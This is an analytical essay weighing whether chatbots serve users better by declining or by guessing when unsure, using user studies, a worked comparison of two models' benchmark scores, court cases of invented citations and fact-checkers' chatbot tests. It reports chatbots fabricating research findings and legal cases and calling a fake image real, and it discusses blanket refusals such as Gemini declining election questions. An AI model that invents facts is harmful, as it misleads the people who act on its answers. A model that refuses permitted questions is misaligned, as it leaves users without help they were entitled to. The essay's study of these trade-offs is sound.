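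Test makers can name their filter models and publish the selection rule with almost no effort. Phang and colleagues advise against using a filter model's own score to judge how difficult a test is, and readers can follow that advice only if they know which models were used as filters.

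## Whether users are better served by a model that declines more often

A benchmark can measure how often a model declines, but whether declining helps depends on the user. Users may act on a wrong answer, but if the model declines, they have to look elsewhere or go without. The evidence about users is less direct than the evidence about models because the main experiments on people vary how confident a chatbot sounds and don't test refusals.

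### The case for declining and the case for answering

OpenAI is a prominent advocate of declining, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports. The main argument for declining is that a confident error can go unnoticed. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading in the summary that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper, a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change that didn't measure memory.

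Checking would catch such errors, but it takes time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports from its literature review that users rarely check answers systematically and tend to trust answers with references, even when the references are invented. According to Open Data Institute research summarised in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgement better than their own.

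On the other side, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of their questions. Only the companies have the data to test that prediction. Errors may drive people away too. One of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) expected to give up on AI after a confident answer that turned out to be wrong.

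A refusal doesn't always lead people to a better source. In the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute put 100 election questions to three chatbots. Its report, *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, found that Google's Gemini often declined, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. Gemini's refusals probably came from a company policy on elections rather than uncertainty about the facts, but the effect on a voter is similar. A voter who got a refusal could get an answer, accurate or not, from another chatbot in seconds.

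A wrong guess can also be useful, since a half-right case name or an approximate date may be enough to find the correct one in a search engine. And many errors do little harm, as users recognise. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence in health advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes.

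### One decision with numbers

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are near opposite extremes among the leading models on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, yet both score 46 on the Index.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 50 |

Suppose a right answer saves a user the ten minutes it would take to find the fact elsewhere. One user spends a minute checking each answer and catches every error. Another can't check answers and acts on every one. Neither user gains or loses anything from a refusal.

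| User | Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Minutes gained with Fable 5.1 | Minutes gained with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every answer | never acts on one | 590 | 430 |
| Can't check | 5 minutes | 570 | 470 |
| Can't check | 10 minutes | 460 | 460 |
| Can't check | 1 hour | −640 | 360 |
| Can't check | 5 hours | −5,920 | −120 |

A user who checks answers is better served by Fable 5.1, which guesses more often, as long as a check takes less than half as long as a search. Fable 5.1 gives that user 40 more answers to check than Argon does, but saves 20 searches. Illingworth estimates that his own check, which is to ask for the original source and look at it, takes about two minutes.

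For the user who can't check answers, the two models are equally useful when a wrong answer hurts as much as a right one helps. If acting on an error wastes an hour, Fable 5.1 does more harm than good, while Argon is still useful. If it wastes five hours, neither model is worth consulting on questions this hard. On easier questions, both models would make fewer errors, and the choice between them would matter less.

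Most people fall between these two users, checking some answers and not others. If an unnoticed error wastes an hour, and the user picks answers to check at random, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only for someone who checks at least 86% of them. Few people are likely to check that many. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 respondents, 14 said they always verify a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never do, and the rest said they sometimes do. People may well overstate such habits in a survey. Only 39% named high stakes as a reason for double-checking.

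Users could check fewer answers by focusing on the ones likely to be wrong, but they would need some sense of which those are.

### Experiments on trust and reliance

Warren and colleagues tested whether people have that sense. In June 2025 they showed one screenshot of a chatbot conversation to each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The question was about house plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most people also saw a cue that the chatbot was more or less confident, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a line claiming that experts agreed.

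People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence cue, correct answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers with a high-confidence cue also averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. The cue affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither effect was large, at roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Warren and colleagues found no sign that people discounted the high-confidence cue when the answer was wrong.

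This somewhat supports the claim that people prefer confident answers, and so the worry that training on people's ratings teaches models to guess, though the preference was slight. Each person in this experiment saw only one response, and the preference might be stronger when people compare two side by side, as raters often do for AI developers.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot, also on a five-point scale, rose by 0.45 on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, about three times as much. If a developer cared only about trust and a refusal left trust unchanged, that ratio would justify having the model answer only when it was at least about 75% confident. But developers may also care about other things, and the experiment didn't include a chatbot that declined, so it didn't measure how refusals affect trust. Trust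 may also have had more room to fall than to rise.

High-confidence cues also led to a slightly larger drop in trust after the reveal, averaging 0.57 compared with 0.41 for low-confidence cues. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious cues may be preferable. But their participants judged a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the study can't show whether such cues would help people act correctly.

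In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 participants to answer eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty indicated for the whole response, for each step of the reasoning or for individual words.

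| Uncertainty shown for | Effect compared with no indication |
|---|---|
| The whole response | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking elsewhere |
| Individual words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made participants' answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help, and the study, with 192 people in four groups, could also have missed a modest gain. The drop in checking is more worrying, because people who saw uncertainty for each step seem to have relied on the display instead of looking for outside evidence, and the model's confidence scores are often high even when it is wrong.

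The wording of an expression of doubt also affects how much people rely on a model. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Villavicencio and colleagues summarise, answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal phrase ("there is an uncertainty, but...") was less effective. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a response reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more of the right ones. Expressions of doubt help users decide which answers to trust only when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

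### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the best public record of people acting on false answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

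Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He had identified 2,334 by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They can face worse than a fine. In one of the earliest cases, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs.

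These cases are a strong argument against relying on users to check a model's answers. Anyone can look up whether an American court decision exists, and Hicks describes free tools for this. Lawyers are trained to check and have a professional duty to do so, yet Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, points out that they kept filing invented citations despite court orders and courses on the subject. Although these lawyers could check a citation in a minute, they behave like the users in the worked example who can't check.

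The number of cases can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble or contained errors that no one caught. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. His quarterly count also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better models and tools.

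Part of that fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, so Charlotin has since added more than 200 older ones. He will probably find more from recent quarters too. But use of AI in legal work has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Even a constant number of cases could therefore mean fewer errors per user. Fear of sanctions may also have made lawyers more careful.

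A model that declined more often would have prevented some of these filings. It would also have left many people who had no lawyer without its help on that point, although citing an invented precedent in court is worse than citing none.

### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

Harm is harder to trace outside the courts, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has recorded what chatbots answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, it asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The transparency score covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits.

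Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots repeatedly presented outdated information as current, and rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere. Declining to answer wouldn't be the best remedy for either error, because someone asking about an entitlement needs the date of the figure, or the rules for Scotland as well as England. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is better for identifying kinds of error than for measuring how common they are.

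In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to fact-check. It listed 39 major errors in five months, 33 made before it published its articles and six made afterwards. Several entries cover more than one model, and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Most of the errors concerned images and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

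OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer access rather than the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when Google repeated the test. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That may excuse a failure to recognise a fake, but it strengthens the case for declining, because a model that can't see a picture has no basis for calling it real.

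### Alternatives to a bare refusal

A model that is unsure can offer its guess and label it as uncertain instead of declining. This gives users who can check the guess a lead to follow. Users who can't check it have only the label to warn them, and Warren and colleagues' low-confidence cues lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points out of 5. A drop that small is unlikely to stop many people from acting on a wrong dose. A labelled guess therefore seems a good substitute for a refusal only when errors do little harm or are easy to check.

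Confidence labels are also ambiguous. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it themselves. Most preferred numbers to words, but people in the experiment trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than answers with a plain label.

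A model can also give a partial answer. KGHaluBench, a test by Robertson and colleagues, scores a missing fact no better than an invented one, but the difference is large for a user who can't check the answer. A reply that gives the known facts and omits the rest is better than a refusal, while one that invents the rest is probably worse.

When a question is unclear, a model can ask what the user means. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built this into GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from official guidance, after noticing that some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope and that 90% of its answers are accurate. If both figures describe the same questions, about 79 in 100 get an accurate answer, nine get a faulty one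 and 12 get none. Many of the faulty answers covered only part of the question.

In a follow-up survey of GOV.UK Chat's users, 73% found it useful. The survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The assistant leaves about one question in eight unanswered, but this doesn't appear to have put most of its users off. They were using it for a specific purpose, though, and people may expect more from a general chatbot.

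A model can also point to a source. In a second experiment described by Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong ones. Merely displaying sources made answers seem more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they might not open a source, especially in a hurry, and they preferred designs that show the relevant passage next to the claim. Pointing to a source without offering a guess avoids some of this problem, because the user has to open the source to get an answer.

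### Whether closed-book results carry over to search

Many chatbots now search the web when they lack an answer, which should make both guessing and declining rarer. Search reduces errors without removing them. On HalluHard, it roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In late 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. The case was understood to have come from an AI response during an internet search, according to *The Guardian*, as quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

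Assistants with search also misreport the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, according to the newsletter Popular Information. That figure includes missing context and poor sourcing, so it is not an error rate. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of all answers. For Gemini, 72% of answers had sourcing problems.

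On Google's FACTS suite, models that declined more often in closed-book tests also tended to decline more often when they could search. Closed-book tests are less reliable for predicting how many errors an answer will contain, because an assistant with search can also choose a poor source, misread a good one or mix up two figures.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found that answers about the news contained at least one false claim 25% of the time for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average source quality in the evaluation, so good sources evidently didn't prevent false claims. Many mistakes in finance answers were small and precise, such as a share price a few dollars out or a date one day off. A user would be unlikely to notice them, and a model that has just read a relevant page may have little reason to decline.
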